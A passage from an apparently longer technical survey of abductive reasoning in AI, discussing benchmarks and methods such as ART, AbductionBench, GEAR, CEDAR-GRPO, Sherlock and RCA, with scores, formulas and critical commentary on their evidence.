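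The predicted future is also unusual as evidence, because V-JEPA 2 calculates it entirely from the observed frames. It therefore adds no information about the scene beyond what was in those frames and what the network had already learned. It may present that information in a more usable form, but it cannot provide a surprise that shows the first description was wrong, as dry roofs would for someone who had assumed rain.

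The experiments do not establish whether the predicted future is useful. In one, the team removed all change over time from both the observed and the predicted frames, and the score for physical outcomes fell from 0.79 to 0.56, not far above guessing. Motion therefore matters, but no test removed only the prediction. In other experiments, the team hid one object from the final stage. Accuracy fell from 72 to 63 per cent when the hidden object was the one a physics question was about, but only to 71 when it was irrelevant. The system evidently uses information about the right objects, as any good object tracker would. Part of the gain over V-JEPA 2 may also come from training on labelled objects and contacts, which V-JEPA 2 did not get.

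The best argument for calling the system abductive is that a network can learn to give the best explanation directly, without searching for it each time, much as an experienced doctor recognises a common illness at a glance. But a definition that broad, like the one Peirce applied to the azalea, does not distinguish this system from V-JEPA 2. The tests do not support the name either, because they cover predicting what will happen next and recognising actions in video, but not explaining why something happened. For now, "abductive" seems to be mostly a label. The claim would be stronger if the system kept several descriptions of a scene, predicted a future from each, and dropped those that the next frames contradicted.

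## How language models generate and choose explanations

A logic program can explain an observation only if somebody has written rules that cover it. Language models can propose a cause for almost any everyday situation without such rules, because their training text describes many such situations, including wet streets, burst water mains, quarrels and illnesses. But they have no written priors or constraints to inspect, so researchers evaluate them mainly through tests.

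### Two observations and a gap between them

Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, built an early test called ART from 20,000 short stories and more than 200,000 hypotheses. Each item gives two observations in the order they happened, and the task is to explain what happened in between. In one item, Brad gazes into a fountain downtown, then walks away whistling happily. In the selection task, the model chooses between two hypotheses, that he made a wish with a penny or that he made one on a shooting star. In the generation task, the model writes its own explanation.

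Selection can follow Bayes's rule. If $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the two observations, the best hypothesis is

$$h^* = \arg\max_h P(h \mid O_1, O_2) = \arg\max_h P(h \mid O_1)\,P(O_2 \mid h, O_1)$$

The first factor is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis given the story's beginning. The second is the likelihood of the ending. Brad could end up whistling after either wish, so the likelihoods are about equal and the choice depends on the prior. The prior is higher for the coin, because people at fountains usually throw in coins and seldom see shooting stars.

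The study compared five versions of this calculation, four of which leave something out:

- Hypothesis only, $P(h)$, ignores the story. It shows how much a model can guess from the wording of the hypotheses.
- First observation only, $P(h \mid O_1)$, ignores the ending.
- Second observation only, $P(h \mid O_2)$, ignores the beginning.
- The linear chain, $P(h \mid O_1)\,P(O_2 \mid h)$, uses both observations but lets the beginning affect the ending only through the hypothesis.
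- The fully connected version is the whole formula.

The linear chain and the full formula differ when the beginning also affects the ending. Suppose Ann breaks her leg and later arrives late on the third floor, and the hypothesis is that the lift was out of order. In the linear chain, a broken lift delays Ann as much as anyone else, while the full formula takes her leg into account.

On ART, the best model in 2019 chose correctly 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 91.4 per cent for people. *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey by Salimi and colleagues, reports 87.2 per cent for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. More recent scores come from *AbductionBench*, a collection of tests by an overlapping team (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026). The team ran 50 ART items three times on each of eight models, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

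| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 71.3% | 87.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 65.3% | 74.7% |

With 50 items, each one counts for two points, so the gaps among the top four models, and between them and the human score, mean little. The eight models do not include the strongest ones of late 2026. The ART selection task is now too easy to distinguish good models from one another.

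### Choosing an explanation and proposing one

AbductionBench puts 27 such datasets into a common format, with 50 items that Salimi and colleagues drew from each. The datasets cover everyday stories, murder puzzles, medical cases, computer failures and scientific hypotheses. The model gets all the evidence at once in 21 of them, asks for evidence in five, and receives it in stages in one.

The eight models did much worse at proposing explanations than at choosing them. Averaged over the models and both ways of answering, ART scores fell from 84.5 per cent for choosing to 38.2 per cent for proposing. On e-CARE, a test about everyday causes, they fell from 82.8 to 47.5 per cent.

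Part of this drop comes from the scoring. Another language model graded each written explanation against a single reference explanation, and it was instructed to give zero to any answer that named a different cause. If the reference explanation is that Brad tossed a coin, "he ran into an old friend at the fountain" scores zero, though it explains the whistling just as well. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues instead scored ART generation by having a language model compare each explanation with one written by a person. The model preferred GPT-5.4's explanation 71.3 per cent of the time.

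Medical diagnosis gives a fairer comparison because diseases have names. In the survey's tests on DDXPlus, a set of artificial patient records, GPT-5.4 had the right disease among its top three 98.7 per cent of the time when given a list to rank, but only 63.0 per cent when it had to name diseases itself. The list clearly helped here, but for everyday stories we cannot tell how much of the gap is real until the scoring accepts good alternatives.

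Selection also gets harder when more than one hypothesis may be right. Allowing this in AbductionBench lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average and by 27.7 points for the smallest model. A model can pick the better of two explanations just by ranking them, but when more than one may be right, it must decide whether each is good enough. Lipton likewise held that the best explanation should be accepted only if it is good enough.

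Choosing an explanation in a short test item may require little reasoning. TypeSafe AI sells Jev, a system that returns a choice with probabilities and writes no text. Jev chose correctly on 86.7 per cent of ART items, about as well as some of the language models. On True Detective, a set of long mystery stories with many clues, Jev scored 36.0 per cent and the best language model scored 73.3 per cent.

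The survey also collects published scores for three kinds of reasoning. The median accuracy was 80 per cent for deduction, 42.5 for abduction and 28.8 for induction. Salimi and colleagues advise caution, since few studies test the same model in the same way on all three. The ranking may depend more on which tests researchers happened to write than on the models.

### When written reasoning helps

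Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers, known as chain-of-thought prompting, had very uneven effects. These are the examples that Salimi and colleagues pick out:

| Test | What the model must do | Model | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuLR | Find a missing fact among abstract rules | Qwen-3.5-4B | 13.3% | 68.0% |
| ProofWriter | Find the fact that completes a proof | Gemma-4-E2B | 15.3% | 52.7% |
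| MedCaseReasoning | Diagnose a patient | Qwen-3.5-4B | 23.3% | 42.7% |
| UNcommonsense | Explain an unlikely outcome | Qwen-3.5-2B | 34.7% | 18.7% |
| Matter to Mechanism | Propose a mechanism in materials science | GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.7% | 64.7% |
| UniADILR | Find what explains a statement in a set of rules | Gemma-4-E4B | 40.0% | 2.7% |

They conclude that written reasoning helps when a model has to derive the explanation by linking several facts, and often hurts when it has to invent one freely. The first claim is plausible because NeuLR names its objects with meaningless strings, so a model cannot guess the answer from general knowledge and must work back through the rules. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The largest loss was on UniADILR, a formal task with exact answers that involves little free invention, and written reasoning raised Gemini-3.8-Flash's score on the same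 task from 72 to 76 per cent.

These are also extreme cases. Averaged over all the datasets, the largest gain for any model was about 10 points and the largest loss about 1.5. The Qwen models often failed to complete the written-reasoning runs, and their scores count only the completed ones. If they tended to finish the easier items, some of their gains are exaggerated.

The models were less accurate when they wrote long reasoning than when they wrote shorter reasoning. On short questions, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5 per cent of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1 per cent when it wrote eight. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 74.2 per cent at six steps to 47.9 per cent at twelve. On the longest questions, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 27.5 per cent when it answered directly, 85.8 per cent when it wrote three or four steps, and 33.3 per cent when it wrote eight.

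Differences in question difficulty could produce this whole pattern. Suppose a model writes three steps on the easy half of the questions and gets 90 per cent right, and writes eight steps on the hard half and gets 40 per cent right. Suppose also that it would do as well on each question without writing any steps, so that its direct score is 65 per cent. A graph of accuracy against length would then start above the direct score and fall well below it, even though the steps did no harm.

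Salimi and colleagues found the decline within individual datasets and within groups of questions of similar length, which rules out some explanations. They call the relation only an association, and questions in the same dataset still differ in difficulty. Each model answered every question three times, but they do not report comparing its longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which would remove most of the effect of difficulty.

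In the written steps of three of the stronger models, correct and incorrect reasoning differed most in whether the right explanation stayed under consideration. It came up in 36 per cent of the steps when the answer was correct and 16 per cent when it was not. Correct reasoning also used somewhat more of the evidence (72 per cent of the observations against 61). It made almost no difference whether the reasoning moved from evidence to explanation or assumed an explanation and then justified it (the scores were 0.70 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1).

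Sometimes a model's answer does not follow from its steps. In a mystery about a customer who dies in a department store fitting room, GPT-5.6-Luna worked out the times, correctly called Justin Tanner a likely suspect, and then answered Ed Puckett. Such cases are a good reason to treat the steps as text the model writes, as Salimi and colleagues do, rather than as a record of how it reached its answer.

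### Evidence that arrives in turns

In the five interactive datasets, the model plays a role such as a doctor questioning a simulated patient or an engineer running checks on a failing computer system. Scores were low, with the best model getting 58 per cent on VivaBench, which imitates an oral medical examination, and 10 per cent on finding the fault in a cloud system.

Only 35 per cent of these episodes began with a question or check relevant to the right answer. Those episodes ended in a correct diagnosis 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent for the others. This does not show that a good first question causes a good diagnosis, because a model that understands the case will both ask better questions and diagnose better. Later questions were less often relevant. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the share of relevant questions fell from 52 to 25 per cent, partly because only the harder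 episodes last long.

AthenaBench tests more directly whether models revise their explanations. The model must name the hacker group behind an attack from 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, which arrive over four to six turns. It names one group after every turn and can see all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers. Eight models each worked on 50 cases, and in 78.5 per cent of these 400 episodes the model named the same group every time. Only seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a correct last one, and two went from correct to wrong.

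Most of the answers the models kept were wrong. The models ended with the correct group in only about 79 of the 400 episodes, and in at least 240 they gave the same wrong name from beginning to end. Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence.

Another possible reason is that some models don't know enough about the correct group to think of it, in which case more evidence cannot help. Qwen-3.5-2B did change its answer often, in 48 per cent of episodes, but never reached the correct one. Showing the models a list of groups after the last turn would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning in these tests, or set it to the minimum, so the result applies to quick answers.

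### Scoring when several explanations are good

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, avoid reference answers by using puzzles in which each hypothesis is a small computer program. Suppose the observations are that 1 gives 1, 10 gives 1 and 100 gives 1. Three different rules fit: reverse the digits, divide the number by itself, or always answer 1. GEAR runs the programs on a set of further inputs and scores them on three criteria:

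- Consistency means that a hypothesis reproduces every observation.
- Generalizability is the share of the further inputs for which it gives an answer.
- Diversity measures how much the hypotheses in a set disagree. One measure, $\gamma$, is the average number of different answers per input. The other, $\beta$, takes each pair of hypotheses, divides the predictions they share by all the distinct predictions they make, subtracts the result from 1, and averages over the pairs.

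For example, take the inputs 0, 1, 12 and 20:

| Input | Reverse the digits | Divide by itself | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No answer | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

"Divide by itself" has a generalizability of 0.75, while "reverse the digits" and "always 1" each have 1. Together, "reverse the digits" and "always 1" make seven distinct predictions and share one, so $\gamma$ is 7/4 and $\beta$ is 6/7. "Divide by itself" and "always 1" together make four distinct predictions and share three, so $\gamma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 1/4. Comparing predictions can show that two formulas are nearly the same hypothesis even when their wording differs.

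He and colleagues asked nine models for hypotheses on 1,500 problems, and kept asking for new ones until the model had given three bad ones. Of the 50,340 hypotheses, 17,835 fitted the observations. Most of the others contradicted at least one observation, and 4,346 were not usable programs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones probably do better.

When He and colleagues tested the model's consistent hypotheses on hidden observations, as ordinary benchmarks do, about 80 per cent counted as wrong. Those hypotheses were false, because they contradicted the hidden observations, but they fitted everything the model had seen. The test therefore penalised the model for failing to guess what it had no means of knowing.

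GEAR measures how many different consistent hypotheses a model can supply, but not how plausible each one is. For example, a program that returns 1 for the numbers 1, 10 and 100 and 7 for everything else is consistent, covers every input and adds a great deal of diversity, yet nobody would consider it a good explanation. Choosing well among the candidates requires something like a prior.

The method also needs hypotheses that a computer can run, and "Brad tossed a coin" is not one. For such explanations researchers mostly use a language model as the judge, which is cheap and can recognise the same idea in different words. It has several weaknesses:

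- If the judge compares the answer with one reference, it still rejects good alternatives.
- If it compares two explanations and picks the better one, it may prefer a style of writing to a better explanation.
- Researchers often do not know how frequently it is wrong. In AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues checked random samples by hand and improved the instructions, but did not measure the judge's accuracy systematically.

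The choice of measure can change which model comes first. On UNcommonsense, Salimi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference explanations in wording and meaning. When a language model instead judged which explanation was better, it chose GPT-5.4's over the human-written ones 84 per cent of the time, but DeepSeek's only 54.5 per cent of the time. The similarity scores of all eleven models lay between 87.9 and 89.9, a range too narrow to separate good explanations from bad ones.

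### Training models to explain better

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, tried to improve abduction in general by training models on several kinds of abductive task. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the well-rewarded ones. The procedure has these steps:

1. They collected 2,400 problems from seven datasets and used 1,920 of them for training. Some problems ask for a missing fact or a hidden rule, and others for a choice between explanations.
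2. The model writes four attempts at each problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
3. A program checks whether the final answer is correct and gives 1 or 0.
4. A language model lists the details in the problem and marks which ones the reasoning accounts for. The share it accounts for is the coverage reward.
5. The same judge gives a direction reward of 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it is mixed.
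6. The reward is the average of the three numbers. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the other three and favours those that did better.

In symbols, the reward is

$$R = \frac{r_{\text{cor}} + r_{\text{cov}} + r_{\text{dir}}}{3}$$

A correct answer scores (1 + 2/3 + 1)/3, or 0.89, if its reasoning accounts for two of three details and goes in the rewarded direction. Because the weights are equal, a wrong answer with perfect reasoning scores 0.67, twice as much as a correct answer whose reasoning scores zero.

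The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion weights and tested them on 11 tasks that were not in the training data. The new method improved every model on every task. The average gain was 7.4 points over the original models and 2.7 points over models trained with the correctness reward alone. So most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on these problems, and about a third came from the two extra rewards.

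Four of the 11 tasks were controls that do not involve abduction, such as predicting an effect from its cause or tracking where objects are in a story. They improved too. From the paper's scores for each task, one can calculate the average gains in points for each group of tasks, here for three of the four models:

| | Seven abductive or related tasks | The same without murder mysteries | Four controls |
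|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness reward alone | 6.7 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, added by the two other rewards | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, correctness reward alone | 5.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, added by the two other rewards | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, correctness reward alone | 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, added by the two other rewards | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

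The team designed the coverage and direction rewards for abduction, but the rewards helped the control tasks more than the abductive tasks in two of these models and slightly less in the third. We would expect this if the rewards teach a model to read carefully and delay its conclusion, which helps with almost any long question.

Most of the correctness reward's apparent advantage for abduction comes from the murder mysteries, where scores rose by 21 to 30 points. These mysteries have two suspects, so guessing gives about 50 per cent. The original models scored between 20 and 26 per cent, which suggests that they often failed to give a usable answer. After the full training they scored between 48 and 57 per cent. The largest gain in the study, 30.8 points, therefore took a model from well below guessing to slightly above it. Similarly, the object-tracking task accounts for most of Qwen3-4B's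 gain on the controls, and with so few tasks, one such result can decide the comparison.

The best evidence that abductive problems matter comes from a separate experiment with general reasoning problems. Training Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on these in the same way, with correctness as the only reward, lowered their average scores by 0.8 and 1.7 points, whereas the abductive problems had raised them by 5.9 and 3.8. Training on worked solutions to the abductive problems, without reinforcement learning, did not help either. Something in the abductive problems improved performance on other tasks, including tasks that are not abductive.

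Salimi and colleagues also report that the reasoning became more abductive. In the model they analysed, the share of details the reasoning covered rose from 33 to 53 per cent, and the direction score rose from 0.21 to 0.60. Rewarding a behaviour usually produces more of it, and the team acknowledges that the test may be circular because language models judged both the training and the results. The trained model also considered more alternatives, corrected itself more often and expressed more uncertainty, although training did not reward these behaviours. It is unclear whether these changes are improvements, because in AbductionBench, self-correction and uncertainty in the middle of the reasoning were associated with wrong answers, and direction made no difference to accuracy.

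### Do models prefer simpler explanations?

None of these scores measures simplicity, and the coverage reward could even favor more complicated explanations. For example, "It rained, and tarpaulins covered all the roofs" accounts for both the wet street and the dry roofs, so it would receive the full coverage reward.

In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (which has also appeared as *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*), Sun and Saparov (2025) directly tested whether models give simple explanations. They gave models an incomplete description of a small artificial world and some observations, asked for hypotheses that would explain the observations, and scored the hypotheses partly on simplicity. The models managed simple worlds but struggled to find good hypotheses in more complex ones.

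A model can fail this test by generating the simple hypothesis but choosing a more complicated one, or by never generating the simple one. Lombrozo's study of alien diagnoses isolated people's preference between explanations by giving them both. The same design would work for models, with the frequency of each disease stated so that researchers can calculate when the simpler diagnosis is also more probable.

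## Inferring what a single image implies

The stories in ART come with the relevant facts already written down. A photograph of a wet street also shows shop signs, parked cars, litter and clouds, so a reasoner has to work out which details bear on what happened.

For *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (2022), Hessel, Hwang and colleagues asked people which details they noticed in pictures and what they concluded from them. The resulting dataset, Sherlock, has 103,000 images and 363,000 pairs of a clue and an inference. The study tested models from 2021 or earlier, so its scores don't show how well newer models perform.

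A clue is something visible in the picture, which the annotator marks with one or more rectangles and describes in a few words. An inference is something the picture does not show but the annotator concludes from the clue. For example, annotators inferred from "people wearing nametags" that the people do not know each other, from smoke at an outdoor gathering that somebody was grilling, and from wet pavement that it had rained recently.

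About 81,000 of the images are photographs from Flickr and 22,000 are stills from films. Hessel and colleagues recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 266 who passed a test and a training round. After some annotators said there was little to infer from the many pictures of grazing zebras, the team removed some of the similar images. Each annotator wrote three to five pairs per image and rated each inference as definite (31 per cent), likely (51 per cent) or possible (18 per cent). Other workers then checked 17,000 pairs and found 97.5 per cent reasonable.

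Nobody could check whether the inferences were true, such as whether it had rained on that pavement. A "correct" inference in Sherlock is therefore one an annotator wrote, and it may reflect the annotator's assumptions. In an early trial, 70 workers described a bedroom with action figures on the bed, and many inferred that it belonged to a boy. Hessel and colleagues stress that they study such inferences without endorsing them.

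### One score, three tests

Every model in the study takes an image $i$, a region $r$ and a candidate inference $f$, and returns a score that should be higher for more plausible inferences. The model does not receive the annotator's description of the clue, so it has to recognise the wet pavement from the image.

Sherlock tests whether a model can select an inference, not whether it can write one. Hessel and colleagues left generation out because a model could write "this is a photo" about every image and always be right. The problem arises because, as van Fraassen pointed out, vaguer claims are more probable.

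The three tests use this score in different ways:

- In retrieval, the model scores about 1,000 inferences for a region. An annotator wrote one of them for that region, and the others come from randomly chosen pairs. The main measure is how often the right one comes first.
- In localization, the model matches the inferences written about an image to the regions they came from. In a harder version it gets no such regions and picks from 100 rectangles that an object detector proposes. Its choice counts as right if the area it shares with the true rectangle is more than half of the area the two cover together.
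- In comparison, the model ranks ten inferences that are all fairly plausible, and the test measures how well its ranking agrees with people's ratings. For every two inferences that people rated differently, the model earns a point if it puts them in the same order.

Hessel and colleagues report comparison scores on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement with people gives 100. If $a$ is the percentage of pairs in the right order, the score is $2(a-50)$. A score of 27.1 means the model ordered about 64 per cent of the pairs as people did. The figures below are values of $a$, for which guessing gives 50.

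### Training a network to match pictures with sentences

The best models in the study started from CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI had trained to match images with text. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, the other half turns a sentence into a list of the same length, and the similarity of the two lists measures how well the image and sentence match.

Hessel and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on Sherlock with contrastive training, which rewards the network for giving true pairs a higher similarity than false ones. Each step takes a batch of $N$ regions with their $N$ inferences. The network calculates the similarity $s_{jk}$ of every region $j$ with every inference $k$, and training lowers the following quantity, called the loss:

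$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right inference among all those in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right region for an inference. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

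Suppose a batch has three inferences. Their similarities to a picture of a wet road, after division by $\tau$, are 2 for "it has rained", 1 for "she works here" and 0 for "this is a side dish". The correct inference, "it has rained", gets a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0)$, or 0.67, which adds 0.41 to the loss before averaging. If training raises its similarity to 4, its probability becomes 0.94 and it adds only 0.07.

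Training treats every other inference in the batch as wrong, even one that fits the image. If two pictures in a batch show wet roads, training pushes each away from the other's inference about rain. The retrieval test has the same flaw, since some of the 999 random inferences may suit the region as well as the correct one. Its scores therefore somewhat understate how often a model's first choice is sensible.

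The formula also determines what kind of plausibility the network learns. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when $s/\tau$ equals, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{picture} \mid \text{inference})}{P(\text{picture})}$$

This is Good's measure of explanatory power, which ignores priors. Ignoring them does no harm in retrieval, because a common inference is also more likely to be among the 1,000 by chance. But people who judge plausibility presumably consider how common things are, and a network that learned this score perfectly could still rank the film crew above the water truck.

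CLIP takes a whole image and has no separate input for a region. Hessel and colleagues therefore marked the region by drawing a purple rectangle with a green border on the image, which in early experiments worked better than changing the network. The network learns to use the rectangle because the same photograph appears in training with different rectangles and different correct inferences, and it could not match each inference to the right copy if it ignored the rectangle.

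The best version also trained on the clues, which are literal descriptions of the image regions. For each example, the team used the inference half the time and the clue the other half, with the word "inference" or "clue" in front so that the network could tell them apart.

### What the models achieved

The table gives results on the test images. The human baselines are people's scores on the same test, graded the same way.

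| Model | Right inference ranked first | Average rank of the right inference | Matching inferences to given regions | Comparison: pairs in the same order as people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.1% | 495 | 30.0% | 49.7% |
| Position and size of the rectangle only | 1.3% | 258 | 57.3% | 50.7% |
| UNITER, an earlier image-and-text network | 19.8% | 40 | 73.0% | 61.5% |
| Largest CLIP, trained on inferences | 31.8% | 19 | 86.6% | 63.0% |
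| Largest CLIP, trained on inferences and clues | 33.4% | 16 | 87.2% | 63.6% |
| People | not measured | not measured | 92.3% | 71.2% |

The best model ranked the right inference first among about 1,000 candidates a third of the time. It came close to the human baseline in matching inferences to given regions, but that baseline comes from one person working through 101 images. When it had to choose from the detector's 100 rectangles, it was right 40.6 per cent of the time, while a perfect choice would have been right 96.2 per cent of the time. In the comparison task, it agreed with people on about 64 per cent of pairs, and people agreed with each other on 71 per cent.

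Inferences were much harder to retrieve than literal descriptions. When the same model retrieved the clue for a region instead of the inference, it ranked the right one first 57.5 per cent of the time. Wording may explain some of the gap, since a clue such as "people wearing nametags" fits far fewer pictures than an inference such as "they are at work".

The model's errors on the comparison task followed no clear pattern. In one picture it misread a "no parking" sign as permission to park, and in another it missed that a florist had set up shop on the deck of a boat. Hessel and colleagues tried to use features of the images and sentences to predict which pictures the model would do badly on, but did little better than chance.

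### What information the models used

To find out what the scores depended on, Hessel and colleagues trained a smaller CLIP several times with part of the input missing.

| What the smaller CLIP received | Right inference ranked first | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The image with the region marked | 30.5% | 60.6% |
| The image with no region marked | 18.1% | 59.5% |
| The region alone, with the rest hidden | 24.8% | 58.9% |
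| The rest of the image, with the region hidden | 18.9% | 58.2% |
| Only the rectangle's position and size | 1.3% | 50.7% |

The last row is close to a blind control, a test with the image removed. It rules out the possibility that the models pick inferences by their wording or by where annotators tend to draw rectangles. Position does help match an image's inferences to its regions. This model scored 57 per cent on that task, against 30 for guessing, presumably because remarks about the weather go with the top of a picture and remarks about shoes with the bottom.

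Retrieval clearly depends on both the region and its surroundings. Neatly stacked cups could be in a bar, a hotel or a shop, and only the rest of the picture can show which. The evidence is weaker for the comparison task. Removing the mark that shows the region lowered agreement by about one point, and the test has only 472 images, so a difference of that size could be due to chance. A model that does about as well without knowing which region the inferences concern may be judging mainly whether they suit the scene.

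Hessel and colleagues also tested whether inferences can be predicted from clues alone, as they could be if every football in the dataset came with "the owner plays football". They trained T5, a language model, to generate the inference from an annotator's clue without the image. For the clue "chipped paint and rusted umbrella poles", its output was that the area was in disrepair. The annotator had inferred that somebody leaves this beach furniture outside at night, which depends on recognising a beach.

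The text-only model scored 59.7 per cent on comparison, against 63.6 for the best CLIP. Hessel and colleagues conclude that text alone is not enough, and the result rules out a perfect mapping from clues to inferences. But the text-only model still achieved about 70 per cent of the best model's gain over guessing. On the validation images, a separate set used to check models during development, it beat the smaller CLIP by 61.4 to 60.1. It had the advantage of a person's description of the relevant detail. Once someone has identified that detail, general knowledge of what usually goes with it seems to account for most of what these models could do on comparison.

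### Why people agree with one another only 71 per cent of the time

The human baseline on comparison is low largely because of how Hessel and colleagues built the test. They scored all the inferences for each picture with a CLIP model trained on Sherlock and kept only those the model rated above the one the annotator had written. They then removed near-repetitions and chose ten. Obviously wrong inferences were unlikely to be chosen, so people had to rank candidates that mostly seemed reasonable. For a picture of men marching with bags, for instance, people were likely to infer that they were soldiers in the Second World War and unlikely to infer that they were porters.

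The rating scale also made agreement harder. Raters gave an inference 1 if it was irrelevant or verifiably wrong, 2 if it was probably true but another region supported it better, and 3 if it was probably true and the marked region supported it. Two raters who both believed it had rained could therefore disagree if one thought a puddle elsewhere in the image was better evidence than the marked pavement. Each inference also had only two ratings, so one careless rating could change the order of the inferences.

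Some disagreement would remain even with a better scale, because the pictures don't show enough to settle the facts. The 71 per cent measures how much people agree on what is plausible, so a model could be right about what happened in a picture and still lose points.

UNITER was far behind the smaller CLIP in retrieval, at 19.8 against 30.6 per cent, but slightly ahead of it on comparison. Hessel and colleagues suggest that the two tests require different skills. The selection of candidates may also have put the CLIP models at a disadvantage, because the ten candidates are ones that a CLIP model had overrated, and other CLIP models probably make similar mistakes.

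### Region Conditioned Adaptation

Two years later, *RCA* (Zhang, Ee and Fernando, 2024) improved on these results with Region Conditioned Adaptation. The method still uses CLIP and scores an inference against a region, but differs in three ways.

RCA's most important change is to CLIP's input. CLIP shrinks every image to a small square, so a marked nametag may cover only a few pixels. RCA enlarges the marked region to a separate square, places it next to the whole image, and processes the two together. During training, the whole image is sometimes plain, sometimes tinted pink over the region, and sometimes marked with a red circle around it. At test time, RCA averages the results for the three versions.

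RCA also leaves most of CLIP's weights as they were and trains small added networks, called adapters. The idea is to teach CLIP about inferences without damaging what it has already learned. One adapter changes the network's attention, the step that determines how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch:

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T} + \hat{Q}\hat{K}^{T}}{\sqrt{D}}\right)V$$

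Here $QK^T$ is CLIP's own table of how relevant the patches are to one another, $\hat{Q}\hat{K}^T$ is a learned correction, $V$ is the information the patches pass on, and $D$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns each row of the table into weights that add up to one.

The last change is to the loss. Hessel's best model was trained on either the clue or the inference in each example, while RCA adds the contrastive losses for both, so that training moves every picture towards its literal description and its inference. Zhang and colleagues also tried a term that pulled the clue and the inference towards each other, but it lowered agreement with people on the validation images from 63.4 to 62.7 per cent. They explain that "the road is wet" does not mean the same as "it has rained before". The road could also be wet because a water truck had passed.

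The table shows how much each change contributed on the test images:

| Version | Weights trained | Right inference ranked first | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, region marked on the image | 150 million | 31.2% | 61.5% |
| Enlarged region added, all weights trained | 150 million | 33.8% | 63.7% |
| Enlarged region added, adapters trained | 42 million | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| The same, with three ways of marking the image | 42 million | 34.8% | 63.1% |
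| The same, with both losses (full RCA) | 42 million | 35.4% | 63.8% |
| Larger CLIP, region marked on the image | 429 million | 37.2% | 64.8% |
| Larger CLIP, full RCA | 90 million | 40.4% | 65.9% |

Most of the gain on the smaller CLIP came from enlarging the region. The adapters matched full training while training fewer than a third as many weights, which saves computation, but they did not make the model better at inference. The attention adapter, tested separately, added only 0.3 points in retrieval and almost nothing on comparison.

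The full RCA model beat Hessel's best model by 7 points in retrieval and 2.3 points in comparison. About half of each improvement came from starting with a larger CLIP. The RCA model still trails the human baseline in comparison by about 5 points.

Zhang and colleagues argue that training on clues and inferences together helps the model learn the causal link between a hypothesis and the observations. The loss doesn't require the model to learn this link, since it rewards any sentence that tends to go with a picture, whether the sentence gives a cause, an effect or just an association. For a picture of a wet road in winter, "It has rained" and "the road will be icy tonight" would both count as good matches, but only the first would explain why the road is wet.

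### What someone did before the picture

Many of Sherlock's inferences concern places or relationships, and nobody can confirm them. If the picture is a frame from a video, earlier frames show what happened before it. *Inferring Past Human Actions in Homes with Abductive Reasoning*, by Tan, Yeo and colleagues (first posted in 2022, final version published in 2025), uses those earlier frames to test whether a model can infer from a single frame what a person has already done.

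One motivating example is a rescue robot that enters the home of an elderly person who has not answered the phone. Everything looks normal except that the back door is open. The robot infers that the person opened it and went into the garden, so it looks there.

The frames come from Action Genome, a collection based on videos of everyday activity at home, with 157 kinds of action, such as "taking a blanket from somewhere". There are three tasks:

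- Name the set of actions the person has performed so far.
- Give those actions in order.
- Answer yes or no to whether the person performed a particular action.

Tan and colleagues count every action from the start of the video through the current frame, an average of 8.9 per image. Because current actions count, a model gets credit for recognising that someone is holding a blanket, which requires little if any inference about the past. Actions from before the video began do not count, even if the image makes them obvious. Some of the counted actions, such as sneezing, usually leave no trace.

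Their models work with pairs made up of the person and one object, such as person and glass or person and cupboard. For each pair, a model gets lists of numbers describing what the person looks like, what the object looks like and what the area containing both looks like, along with word vectors (numerical representations of meaning) for their names. One model combines the person's numbers $h$ with the object's numbers $o$ by multiplying them:

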